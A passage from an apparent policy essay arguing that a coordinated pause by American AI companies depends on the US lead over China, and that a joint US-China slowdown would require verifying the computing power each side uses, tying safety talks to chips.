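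Coordination among American companies would help the careful company that now loses customers by waiting, but it would not by itself settle Trump's worry about letting China gain on the United States. If Chinese laboratories were six months behind and kept up their pace, American companies could pause together for two months and still be four months ahead. A longer pause would need either a larger lead or Chinese participation.

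An American who wants time for safety therefore has a good reason to support chip controls, which might lengthen the lead. Chinese officials who heard that argument would think it confirmed what they had read in the party journal. A slowdown that China joined would avoid this problem, but the two countries would need a way to check how much computing power each was using to train its models. The safety talks would then have to cover chips.
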